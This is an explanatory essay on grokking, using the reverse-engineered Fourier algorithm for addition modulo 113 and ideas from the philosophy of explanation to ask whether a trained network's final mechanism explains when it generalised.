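# Does the algorithm in a trained network explain when it grokked?

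## Grokking and the algorithm found in the finished network

Grokking is a pattern in the training of some neural networks. The network fits its training examples early on, does no better than chance on new examples, and then much later, often abruptly, begins to get those right too. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the function's outputs closer to the right answers. Usually, accuracy on new examples rises along with accuracy on the training examples or levels off below it. In grokking, it rises thousands of steps later, sometimes hundreds of thousands.

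Researchers have worked out how a few small networks that grok compute their answers once trained, in places down to single neurons. Such detailed explanations are rare in machine learning, so these networks are good cases for asking whether explaining how a network works also explains why it grokked when it did.

### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models, here with about 400,000 weights) to fill in the blanks of mathematical tables, a task they compare to solving a Sudoku. One table held the results of division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. The network received each number as an abstract symbol, with no indication that 5 follows 4, so it could learn the structure of arithmetic only from how the symbols combined in the equations.

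In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They used an optimiser without weight decay (a rule that steadily shrinks the weights) here to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used weight decay, which reduced the amount of data the network needed more than any other change to the training procedure.

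The delay before generalisation depends heavily on how much of the table is used for training. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries available for training, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. The time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training examples and on the held-out entries rose nearly together, so there was almost no grokking. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table. Grokking therefore occurs near the smallest training set from which the network can generalise.

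Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression, which are not neural networks. But researchers know most about what the trained network does on arithmetic tasks.

### Terms for a training run

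Researchers divide all the possible examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they use only for measurement. The training fraction is the share of examples in the training set. The loss is a penalty for assigning too little probability to the right answer. At each step an optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss and shifts the weights to lower it. The loss can keep falling after training accuracy reaches 100%, because a right answer with probability 0.9 still has a higher loss than one with probability 0.9999. This is one reason the weights keep changing long after that point.

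A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training, and the final checkpoint is the last one saved. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including its initial weights.

The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights and is the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay reduces it by multiplying every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives this number as 1 − ηλ for AdamW, the usual optimiser in this literature. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ is the weight decay setting. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay removes a thousandth of each weight's value per step. If the training examples had no effect on a weight, it would halve in about 700 steps.

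The memorisation step is the first step at which training accuracy passes a stated threshold, and the grokking step is the first at which test accuracy does. The delay is the grokking step minus the memorisation step. The thresholds differ between papers. Truong and colleagues use 99% for both, while *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) uses 100% for training accuracy and 95% for test accuracy. The choice makes little difference when test accuracy jumps from chance to nearly perfect, but it could shift the delay noticeably when test accuracy climbs slowly, so delays from different papers are only roughly comparable.

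Grokking delays vary widely. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, with half the table used for training, Truong and colleagues measured a mean delay of 1,000 steps. Jeong and colleagues trained twenty networks on 40% of the entries in the permutation table. All twenty had memorised their examples by step 390, but the median grokking step was 64,050. Individual runs grokked between steps 27,600 and 160,500, although they differed only in their random choices.

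### The running case: addition modulo 113

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the network that researchers have reverse-engineered most thoroughly. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network computes by examining its weights and internal activity. The task was addition modulo 113: given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112, output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

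The network is a one-layer transformer that takes three symbols as input, namely a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix, which works as a lookup table, turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. That information passes through 512 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. A final set of weights converts the neurons' outputs into 113 scores, one for each possible answer c, and the network's answer is the c with the highest score.

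Nanda and colleagues trained with AdamW for 40,000 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. They used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set, so each epoch, or pass through the training set, is one step. Memorisation was complete by about step 1,400, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 steps, a delay of roughly 8,000 to 9,000 steps.

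### How the finished network adds

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found in the final checkpoint treats addition as rotation, a method a person would be unlikely to choose. If the numbers 0 to 112 are placed at equal intervals around a circle, each number corresponds to an angle, and adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. Sums wrap around at 113 automatically, because a full turn brings a point back to where it started.

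The numbers can be arranged on the circle in more than one way, because going from one number to the next can mean a turn of 1/113 of the circle, 2/113, or k/113 for any whole number k. We call k the frequency, and the angle per unit is w = 2πk/113. The network in the running example relies on five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and does the same computation for each.

The embedding matrix converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for b. This is easy for a network because a lookup table with 113 rows can hold any function of a.

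The attention heads and neurons then combine the two points. This is the hard part, because it requires multiplying quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. The relevant identities from school trigonometry are

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

(The paper's summary of the algorithm has a misprint in the cosine identity, with cos(wa) where cos(wb) belongs. The identity appears correctly further on.)

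The output weights, finally, compare the result with every candidate answer c by means of a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the weights can store them, and the network needs only a weighted sum to compute cos(w(a + b − c)). This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c equals a + b modulo 113. The score for c is the sum of these cosines over the five key frequencies, each multiplied by its own coefficient.

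A smaller case makes this easier to check. Take addition modulo 7, with a = 3 and b = 5. The right answer is 1, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1. At frequency 1 each unit is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees, so 3 lies at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1. Their sum is 411.4 degrees. Subtract a full turn and 51.4 remains, which is the position of 1. In coordinates, cos(3w) = −0.901, sin(3w) = 0.434, cos(5w) = −0.223 and sin(5w) = −0.975. The first two identities turn these into a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, again the point for 1. The third identity then gives the scores:

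| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer beats its nearest rivals, 0 and 2, by 0.38. Adding frequency 2 raises the margin to 1.60. Doubling the strength of frequency 1 would have raised it only to 0.75, so most of the gain comes from combining two waves whose peaks coincide only at the right answer.

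The need for several frequencies is much greater modulo 113. With any single frequency, some wrong answer scores within 0.002 of the right one. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 still scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but it scores well below zero at frequency 52.

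### Evidence that the network uses this algorithm

Nanda and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that this network adds numbers using sines and cosines, and together they make a strong case. The fact that sines and cosines can be used to add numbers does not prove that the network uses them.

The weights have the structure expected from this algorithm. Any table of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves, and we would expect an arbitrary table to need all 56 available frequencies. Only six contribute appreciably to the embedding matrix, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five. The weights between the neurons and the scores are almost entirely a combination of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

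The internal quantities also match the formulas. Along those ten directions, the neurons' activity closely approximates cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). The formulas explain between 93% and 98% of the variance, which is the share of the variation across inputs that they reproduce. The researchers then fitted the network's more than 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of a, b and c, with a sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)). This fit explained 95% of the variance with only five free coefficients.

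A good fit can still miss something important in the remaining 5%. Ablations test for this by removing a component of the network and measuring how much worse it performs. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the other frequencies were slightly harming performance. Removing the ten sine and cosine directions from the neurons' output raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing among the 113 answers at random (4.73).

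Some of the network remains unexplained. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in a single frequency, and replacing their activity with the formula raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The other 79 follow it less closely. The algorithm also describes some networks better than others. Nanda and colleagues report that all the networks they trained with weight decay that generalised use some variant of it, but in one trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosines explained just 64% of the variance in the scores, although test accuracy was above 99.95%. The account is best supported for the running case and its four repetitions with other seeds, where ablations gave the same pattern.

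### Algorithm and circuit

An algorithm is the procedure a network uses to turn inputs into outputs, described without reference to particular neurons. A circuit is the set of weights and neurons that carries out the algorithm in one network. All five runs learned the Fourier algorithm, but their circuits differ. For example, one relies on frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another on 40, 44 and 53. A run's final mechanism is the algorithm and circuit in its final checkpoint.

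Where the algorithm ends and the circuit begins is partly a matter of choice, and researchers have revised their account of the middle step, where the network combines a with b. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks with different attention layers learn two different procedures, which they called the clock and the pizza. The clock is the procedure described above, in which the network adds the angles. In the pizza, the network adds the coordinates of the two points. The resulting point lies in the direction halfway between them, which still carries information about a + b, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are.

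Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute the division between clock and pizza networks. They examined networks of both kinds, including trained models released by Zhong and colleagues, and found the pizza's geometry in the first layer of neurons in each. They conclude that the literal clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats clock and pizza networks as low-level variants of one abstract algorithm. That algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers.

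*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation in finer detail than the trigonometric identities do, at the level of individual neurons. It studies a simpler network without attention, mostly on the complete addition table modulo 23. Each neuron settles on one frequency and by itself gives a noisy, biased signal about the answer. But neurons that share a frequency have their waves shifted by evenly spread amounts, so their errors largely cancel when the output layer adds their signals. The paper compares this to a majority vote.

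These revisions leave the basic finding intact. The network turns the inputs into waves at a few frequencies, and waves at several frequencies reinforce one another at the right answer. The revisions change the account of how the neurons get from the first step to the second.

### What the description leaves out

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *reverse* question of which circuit a trained network implements from the *forward* question of why training on this data should produce such a circuit. When the circuit will form is a third question, because one could know that training will eventually lead to the Fourier algorithm without knowing whether it will take 2,000 steps or 200,000.

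Nanda and colleagues' five training runs all finished memorising by about step 1,400 and ended with the Fourier algorithm, but they grokked at different times, so the final algorithm alone does not explain the difference in timing. The researchers also tracked the algorithm's growth during training with two measures, restricted and excluded loss, but wrote that they lacked "a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict the transition in advance.

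The key frequencies, the identities and the ablation results all describe the final checkpoint, and none of them includes a training step. On their own, they don't explain why this network generalised at around step 10,000 rather than at step 5,000 or step 50,000.

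## What it means to explain when a network generalises

What an explanation of grokking has to include depends on the question, and "why did the network grok?" can mean at least four things:

- Why does training end with this algorithm?
- Why is there any delay between fitting the training examples and getting new ones right?
- Why does test accuracy jump instead of climbing slowly?
- Why does the jump come at this step and not at another?

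A complete theory would answer all of these questions, but answering one may not help answer the others. For example, a proof that training on modular addition with weight decay always ends in the Fourier algorithm would not explain why Nanda and colleagues' five runs reached it at different times. It also would not explain why generalisation was delayed at all, since a network with enough training data can generalise with almost no delay.

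One plausible reason for the delay is that a network can memorise quickly but takes longer to learn a task's structure. This cannot explain why the delay varied so much among Jeong and colleagues' twenty permutation networks, because it applies equally to all of them. The slowest took nearly six times as long to grok as the fastest.

The abruptness may result from how researchers measure success. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which gradual changes can produce a sudden one. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it can jump while the probability of the right answer rises gradually. Many components can also each grow gradually while their combined effect appears sharp, as happens with some attention heads in controlled experiments. The choice of measure cannot fully explain the abruptness of grokking, because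 the test loss, which has no built-in threshold, also drops sharply after a long plateau. Even a full explanation of why the jump is steep would not explain when it happens, since an equally steep jump could come early or late.

### A circuit growing from almost nothing

A little arithmetic shows how the questions come apart. It is an illustration and not a model of any network. Let g be the strength of the generalising circuit, from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete), and suppose that it grows according to

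dg/dt = r g(1 − g)

where t counts training steps and r sets the pace. Growth is slow at first because there is so little of the circuit, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again near completion.

To find out how long this takes, follow the natural logarithm of g/(1 − g) instead of g itself. Under this equation the logarithm rises by exactly r per step, in a straight line, and it equals zero when g is one half. A circuit that starts at strength g0 therefore reaches half strength after

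(1/r) ln((1 − g0)/g0) steps.

| r | g0 | Steps to half strength | g at step 2,000 | g in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | about 4,600 | 0.069 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | about 9,200 | 0.0007 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.01 | about 9,200 | 0.027 | 1 |

All three circuits end at full strength, so we can't infer r or g0 from the end state. Knowing the date as well would not be enough, because the circuits in the last two rows reach half strength at almost the same step for different reasons. One started a hundred times weaker than the circuit in the top row, and the other grows half as fast. Measuring both at step 2,000 would distinguish them, since one is then about 36 times as strong as the other. Two such measurements in a single run would determine the straight line, and therefore the date, thousands of steps in advance.

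The answers to the other questions can vary independently too. Suppose the network gets a test example right once g passes a threshold, and that the thresholds for different examples lie between 0.45 and 0.55. With r at 0.001, test accuracy then rises from zero to 100% in about 400 steps. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the same rise takes about 4,400 steps, although its midpoint comes at the same step. The delay between memorising and generalising can also vary, because the equation doesn't include memorisation. With the same curve for g, the network in the top row generalises after a long delay if it fits its training examples by step 500, but with no delay if it needs 10,000 steps to fit them.

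In real networks, the pace may vary, and a single number may not capture a circuit's growth. But a theory of the timing still needs some equivalent of r and g0.

### Inner workings and causal history

Philosophers of science have long separated explanations of how a thing works from explanations of how it came about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Wesley Salmon distinguished in 1984 between the etiological side of an explanation, which traces an event's causal history, and the constitutive side, which describes the internal mechanisms that account for the event's nature. Carl Craver and others have since developed the constitutive side, which explains what a whole does by its parts, their activities and their arrangement. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with memory. Explaining how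 children develop the ability to recall past episodes requires a history, while explaining how people encode such episodes requires a description of the working parts.

Nanda and colleagues' account of the addition network is constitutive, meaning that it explains the network's ability to add modulo 113 by what the embedding, the attention heads and the neurons each contribute. Explaining when the network grokked requires a causal history of an event, in which test accuracy crossed a threshold.

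Craver criticised the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a mathematical description of the nerve impulse, for leaving out the molecular mechanisms that open and close channels in the cell membrane. By that standard, the account of the addition network is also incomplete, because some of the neurons follow the formula only loosely. But adding constitutive detail, even down to what every neuron does, would still not explain why the network generalised when it did.

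The final checkpoint comes from step 40,000, about 30,000 steps after the jump, so nothing in it can have caused the jump. Earlier, partial forms of the circuit could have caused it, which is why progress measures track an algorithm's growth during training.

### The warbler's departure

In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August, and gave four answers. Warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter. The species has evolved a genetic make-up that leads it to respond to certain signals, while the screech owl nesting next to it has not. The days had become short enough to make the bird ready to leave. On the 25th, a mass of cold air passed over. Mayr called the first two causes ultimate and the last two proximate, and thought that biologists could have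 avoided many heated arguments by noticing which kind each side had in mind.

For a trained network, the obvious counterpart of evolution is training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also use the word "ultimate", complaining that most work in mechanistic interpretability neglects the ultimate cause of the structures it finds. But the prospect of starvation is as good a reason to leave on the 24th as on the 25th, so it doesn't explain the date. Similarly, the claim that the general solution is simpler than a memorised table gives a reason why the network ends up with that solution, but doesn't by itself explain why it gets there at a particular step.

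Mayr gives an even closer example. Earlier writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. But feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any time, even when it is too young to live on land. The treatment changes when the legs grow without changing their purpose.

Unlike the warbler's migration, grokking may have no external trigger comparable to the cold front. Nanda and colleagues used full-batch training, so no new data arrived between memorisation and generalisation. Apart from rounding errors, the weights and the optimiser's state at the memorisation step already determined when the network would generalise. In a run like this, it makes more sense to look for a slow process during the plateau than for a trigger. Chance could matter more when each update uses a random sample of the data.

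### Explaining where a system settles

Some outcomes can be explained with almost no knowledge of their history. Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) gives an example from population genetics, which Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* sets out in detail. Each individual in a population has one of two traits, and natural selection favours whichever trait is in the minority. Any surplus of one trait therefore shrinks, and the population settles at a fixed mix from nearly any starting point. We can explain that mix without knowing where the population began or what path it took.

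Potochnik uses the more familiar case of a cup of coffee in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*. The coffee is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because the office is at 70 degrees and the cup has stood there for hours. It makes no difference whether the cup first held coffee at 170 degrees or cold tea. Potochnik argues that such an explanation can be better than a record of how the heat escaped, because it also shows how wide a range of starting points leads to the same result.

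This seems the right way to explain why training ends with the Fourier algorithm. If training leads to it from nearly any initial weights, a log of every update in one run would add little. But the explanation is general because it leaves out the details of individual runs, and without them it can't be used to work out when a network generalised. Similarly, calculating when the coffee reached 71 degrees requires its starting temperature and rate of cooling, which correspond to g0 and r.

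Philosophers disagree about whether equilibrium explanations are causal. Sober contrasted them with causal explanations, whereas Pendergraft argues that they still convey causal information. Potochnik points out that changing a room's temperature would change the temperature of the coffee in it. On either view, they explain where a system settles but not when it does so.

It is less clear how much of a network's final state equilibrium explanations cover. Sober distinguished global equilibria, which a system reaches from any starting point, from local ones, which it reaches only from some. The algorithm shared by the five addition runs looks like an equilibrium they all reached, but the runs settled on different frequencies. Training's preference for sparse sets of waves doesn't explain why a network uses its particular handful. An explanation would also have to include the initial weights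 and the random choice of training examples. Even the growth equation has an exception, since a circuit that starts at exactly zero stays there.

### Why this step rather than that one

"Why did it grok at step 10,000?" is still ambiguous, because the answer depends on the comparison. Lipton illustrates this in *Making a Difference* with a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years. If other countries had the drought too, it does not explain why the famine struck India rather than them. The answer may then be that India had not stored enough food. On Lipton's account, we explain a contrast by finding a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other.

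The earliest and latest of Jeong and colleagues' permutation networks to grok did so more than 130,000 steps apart. They differed only in their random choices, so neither the task nor the training fraction explains the gap. But the training fraction is a good explanation for a difference in timing between networks trained on 25% and on 30% of the table. People who disagree about what explains the timing may be making different comparisons.

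The comparison also determines what counts as noise. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who study a phenomenon across many seeds implicitly treat whatever is specific to one seed as noise. This is reasonable when looking for the algorithm that the runs share, but explaining why one run generalised late requires explaining the variation between seeds.

A theory might still explain the typical delay without explaining each run, for example by giving a formula for the median grokking step. Similarly, Mayr notes that biologists can predict that slightly more than 500 of the next 1,000 newborns will be boys, but not the sex of a particular unborn child.

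Under the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, C is a cause of E if some intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation of C that affects E only through C. A good explanation therefore answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, the electric field around a charged wire depends on the wire's shape and charge but not on its colour, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

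In the growth example, r and g0 pass this test. Halving r, for instance, doubles the wait. The fact that g ends at 1 fails the test as an explanation of the timing, because g ends at 1 for every positive r and every starting strength g0 strictly between 0 and 1.

In real networks, it is hard to ensure that a manipulation works only through C. If a researcher raises the weight decay and the network groks sooner, then weight decay affects when the network groks. But the total weight norm may not be what mattered, because the same change also acts separately on the memorising and generalising parts of the network. On the other hand, an explanation need not hold everywhere. Hooke's law relates a spring's force to its extension until the spring stretches too far, and a formula for the delay could likewise explain it over a limited range of settings.

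The test also helps avoid mistaking a prediction for an explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it. Similarly, a quantity that always changes before test accuracy does may predict that change without causing it. To find out, one has to change the quantity directly and see whether test accuracy changes as well.

Lipton remarks that ideally we would compare a case with itself, once with the effect and once without, but that we normally have to settle for a similar case. With a network, researchers can load the same checkpoint twice, change one thing in one copy and continue training both. The unchanged copy shows very nearly what would have happened without the change.

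### The case for studying training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, has argued since before most of the work on timing that interpretability research focuses too much on finished networks. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, compares this habit to biology before Darwin. Animals can have features that have lost their original function, such as the human tailbone, and a trained network may likewise contain structures that mattered only earlier in training or are mere side effects of it. Someone who sees only the end state can easily make up an appealing story about these structures. She proposes repeating any analysis of the final checkpoint on several earlier ones.

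She and her co-authors found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that the networks were trapped in separate basins, regions of weights that training does not easily escape. But the networks in one cluster might still have been on their way to the better one, and the researchers could not rule this out from the final checkpoints alone. In earlier checkpoints, they saw that the networks most central to each cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others crossed over to the better cluster. Grokking poses the same problem, because a network that has not grokked when training stops may be stuck or merely slow.

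Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, extend the argument to the whole field. They treat a model as a snapshot of a process, and would rather ask why it developed a behaviour than why it gave a certain output. In their view, progress would show in a growing ability to predict how training will turn out, redirect it while it is under way, and design it to produce the desired properties. They add that these abilities are signs of understanding but do not amount to it, since one can predict an outcome by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what causes it.

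Their most telling example is class-selective neurons, which are neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers discouraged them from developing these neurons, even though the neurons' obvious meanings had made them seem ideal for understanding a network. Saphra recalls this result in a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Biderman and colleagues describe the neurons as a vestigial remnant of early training.

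"Vestigial" needs a qualification, however, because selective neurons seem to be useful early in training and dispensable later. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports penalising selectivity in three image classifiers, either from the start or only from the fifth pass through the data onward. The networks penalised from the start did worse. Removing selective neurons from a finished network might show that it no longer needs them, but could not show whether it needed them earlier in training.

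Barez and colleagues identify the same limit in ablations generally. Removing a component from the final model can show that a behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not that the component's formation caused the behaviour to appear. Showing that requires interfering with the component's formation. Biderman and colleagues cite one such experiment, which shifted the onset of syntactic structure in a language model.

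### What the finished network can settle

In her essay, Saphra accepts that some claims about a network need no training history, just as people knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution. Her list also jokingly includes the ancient theory that brains are refrigerators, a reminder that the obvious reading can be wrong. Studying a finished network can establish that certain neurons respond to certain properties of the input, or that some information is still accessible inside it. Saphra also concedes that watching training is not enough for causal claims, which require interventions.

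A further defence of static analysis is that a network's present weights alone determine what it computes, whatever its history. To explain why the addition network answers 33 when given 57 and 89, a researcher can follow the waves through the final checkpoint. A record of the preceding 40,000 steps would not improve the explanation, and often no such record is available. Saphra tells Quanta Magazine that companies rarely give researchers access to intermediate checkpoints.

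The class-selective neurons also don't cast much doubt on the Fourier algorithm. In that case, researchers saw a striking pattern and wrongly inferred that the network used it, a mistake that ablations are designed to catch. Saphra worries that a network may behave erratically when it is disturbed in ways it never met in training, so damage from an ablation proves little. This is a fair objection when removing a part makes the network worse, but it is much less persuasive against Nanda and colleagues' finding that deleting everything except the key frequencies from the scores made the network better. Random disruption is unlikely to do that. We cannot tell from the final checkpoint whether the deleted frequencies were left over from memorisation, because that depends on what happened earlier in training.

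The strongest reason to begin with the finished network is practical. Saphra advises repeating an analysis at earlier checkpoints, which requires already having an analysis. To measure g at step 2,000, researchers have to know which of the network's roughly 200,000 weights make up the circuit and what the complete circuit looks like. In the addition network, they learned this from the final checkpoint.

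## Tracing the finished algorithm back through training

Once researchers know which algorithm a trained network uses, they can look for it in earlier checkpoints. If it is already growing while test accuracy is still at chance, they can explain the later jump in accuracy as the late, visible part of a long process.

### Hidden progress

The idea of a progress measure comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), in which Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the right answer is the product of the numbers at a few fixed positions, which the network has to discover. Finding only some of these positions doesn't help, because the product of the numbers at the others is as likely to be 1 as −1. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly.

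Barak and colleagues argued that the optimiser does not find the right positions by luck. The gradient, which sets the direction of each update, is slightly larger for the relevant positions than for the others, and training gradually amplifies this difference. The network was therefore making progress all along, even though the loss did not reflect it. How long a network took also depended on its initial weights, which should make little difference to a purely random search.

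Nanda and colleagues adopted the idea and required a hidden progress measure to "precede" the transition and be "causally linked" to it. The measure should also vary more smoothly. Comparing curves is enough to check whether it precedes the transition, but establishing the causal link is harder.

Barak and colleagues had a theoretical argument for the link, because they could prove that training would amplify a certain mechanism. Nanda and colleagues had no such proof for their transformer, so they started from the finished network, which they had reverse-engineered. Barez and colleagues describe this approach as typical, with researchers deriving the measure from the completed mechanism and then applying it to earlier checkpoints.

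### Restricted and excluded loss

For each candidate answer c, the addition network's scores for all pairs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 table. Any such table can be written as a sum of 12,769 waves in a and b. The Fourier algorithm uses only 20 of these waves. At each of the five key frequencies w, it uses the four products of a sine or cosine of wa with a sine or cosine of wb, which combine into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)).

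Nanda and colleagues compute the *restricted loss* by keeping these 20 waves and a constant and setting all the other waves to zero. Their definition doesn't specify which pairs to use. Lin and Wang, who adapted the measure to a different task in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), computed it on test examples. That is the natural choice for finding out whether the circuit already works on new examples. A fall in restricted loss shows that the key frequencies alone give better answers, even if the whole network's answers are still wrong.

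Nanda and colleagues compute the *excluded loss* in the opposite way, by deleting the key frequencies, keeping everything else, and measuring the loss on the training examples. The network gets these examples right whether it has memorised them or works them out, so its ordinary training loss doesn't show which it is doing. A memorised table should be spread over all the frequencies, so deleting a handful should have little effect on it. A rise in excluded loss therefore shows that the network has come to depend on the key frequencies for answers it used to produce without them, while a fall shows that it is fitting the training examples by other means.

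A simplified case shows how these losses can change while the training loss stays constant. Suppose that on a training pair, the memorised part of the network adds M to the score of the right answer and the Fourier circuit adds G, while the other 112 answers score zero. On a test pair, the circuit still adds G to the right answer, but the memorised part adds M to a wrong answer. Let M shrink as G grows, so that they always sum to 14.

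| M | G | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Test answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 4.73 | 14.0 | wrong |
| 8 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.037 | 0.245 | 2.16 | wrong |
| 6 | 8 | 0.0001 | 0.245 | 0.037 | 0.16 | right |
| 0 | 14 | 0.0001 | 4.73 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | right |

In the second row, restricted loss has already fallen about 95% of the way from pure guessing to zero, yet the network still gets the test pair wrong because the memorised part outweighs the circuit. A small further shift towards the circuit corrects the answer. The real network differed in that its test loss stayed flat during most of the circuit's growth, so M and G can't have traded off as evenly as they do here.

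Nanda and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to track how strongly a few frequencies dominate the weights. It is zero if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches one if a single frequency has all the strength. If five of the 56 frequencies shared all the strength equally, it would be about 0.91. In the finished networks that the researchers trained on 40 to 90% of the table, it was between 0.62 and 0.80 for the embedding matrix and between 0.77 and 0.91 for the weights between the neurons and the scores.

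### Three phases of one training run

With these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided the running case into three phases.

| | Memorisation (steps 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
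| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During memorisation, the network fits its training examples without using the frequencies it later relies on. During circuit formation, it replaces one way of answering the training examples with another, but the loss curves don't show this change because the training loss stays low and the test loss stays high for 8,000 steps. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly throughout this phase and more steeply during cleanup, so the researchers suspected that weight decay drives both phases.

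The jump in test accuracy comes during cleanup, after the network has acquired a circuit that generalises. In the terms of the simplified case, G was already large at step 9,400, but M still had to shrink. A further curve supports this reading. During training, the network was more accurate when the researchers kept only the key frequencies than when they left it intact. It could already generalise, but the rest of its weights added noise to the scores. The circuit was not quite finished, though, since restricted loss kept falling during cleanup.

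The other four seeds gave curves of very similar shape. A network trained without weight decay memorised its examples and never generalised, and its excluded loss did not rise. So training for a long time does not by itself make excluded loss rise.

Excluded loss partly meets the causal requirement, because deleting the key frequencies is an intervention on the network's scores. But like ablations in general, it shows only what the answers depend on at a given checkpoint. It doesn't show that the circuit's growth around step 5,000 caused the jump after step 9,400.

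### What the gradual history explains

The network changes steadily during the plateau between memorisation and generalisation. This counts against at least one alternative explanation of the timing. In 2022, Beren Millidge suggested that the optimiser wanders at random among the many settings of the weights that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. In that case, nothing should improve steadily beforehand. Nanda and colleagues conclude from their measures that the network did not find the solution by chance.

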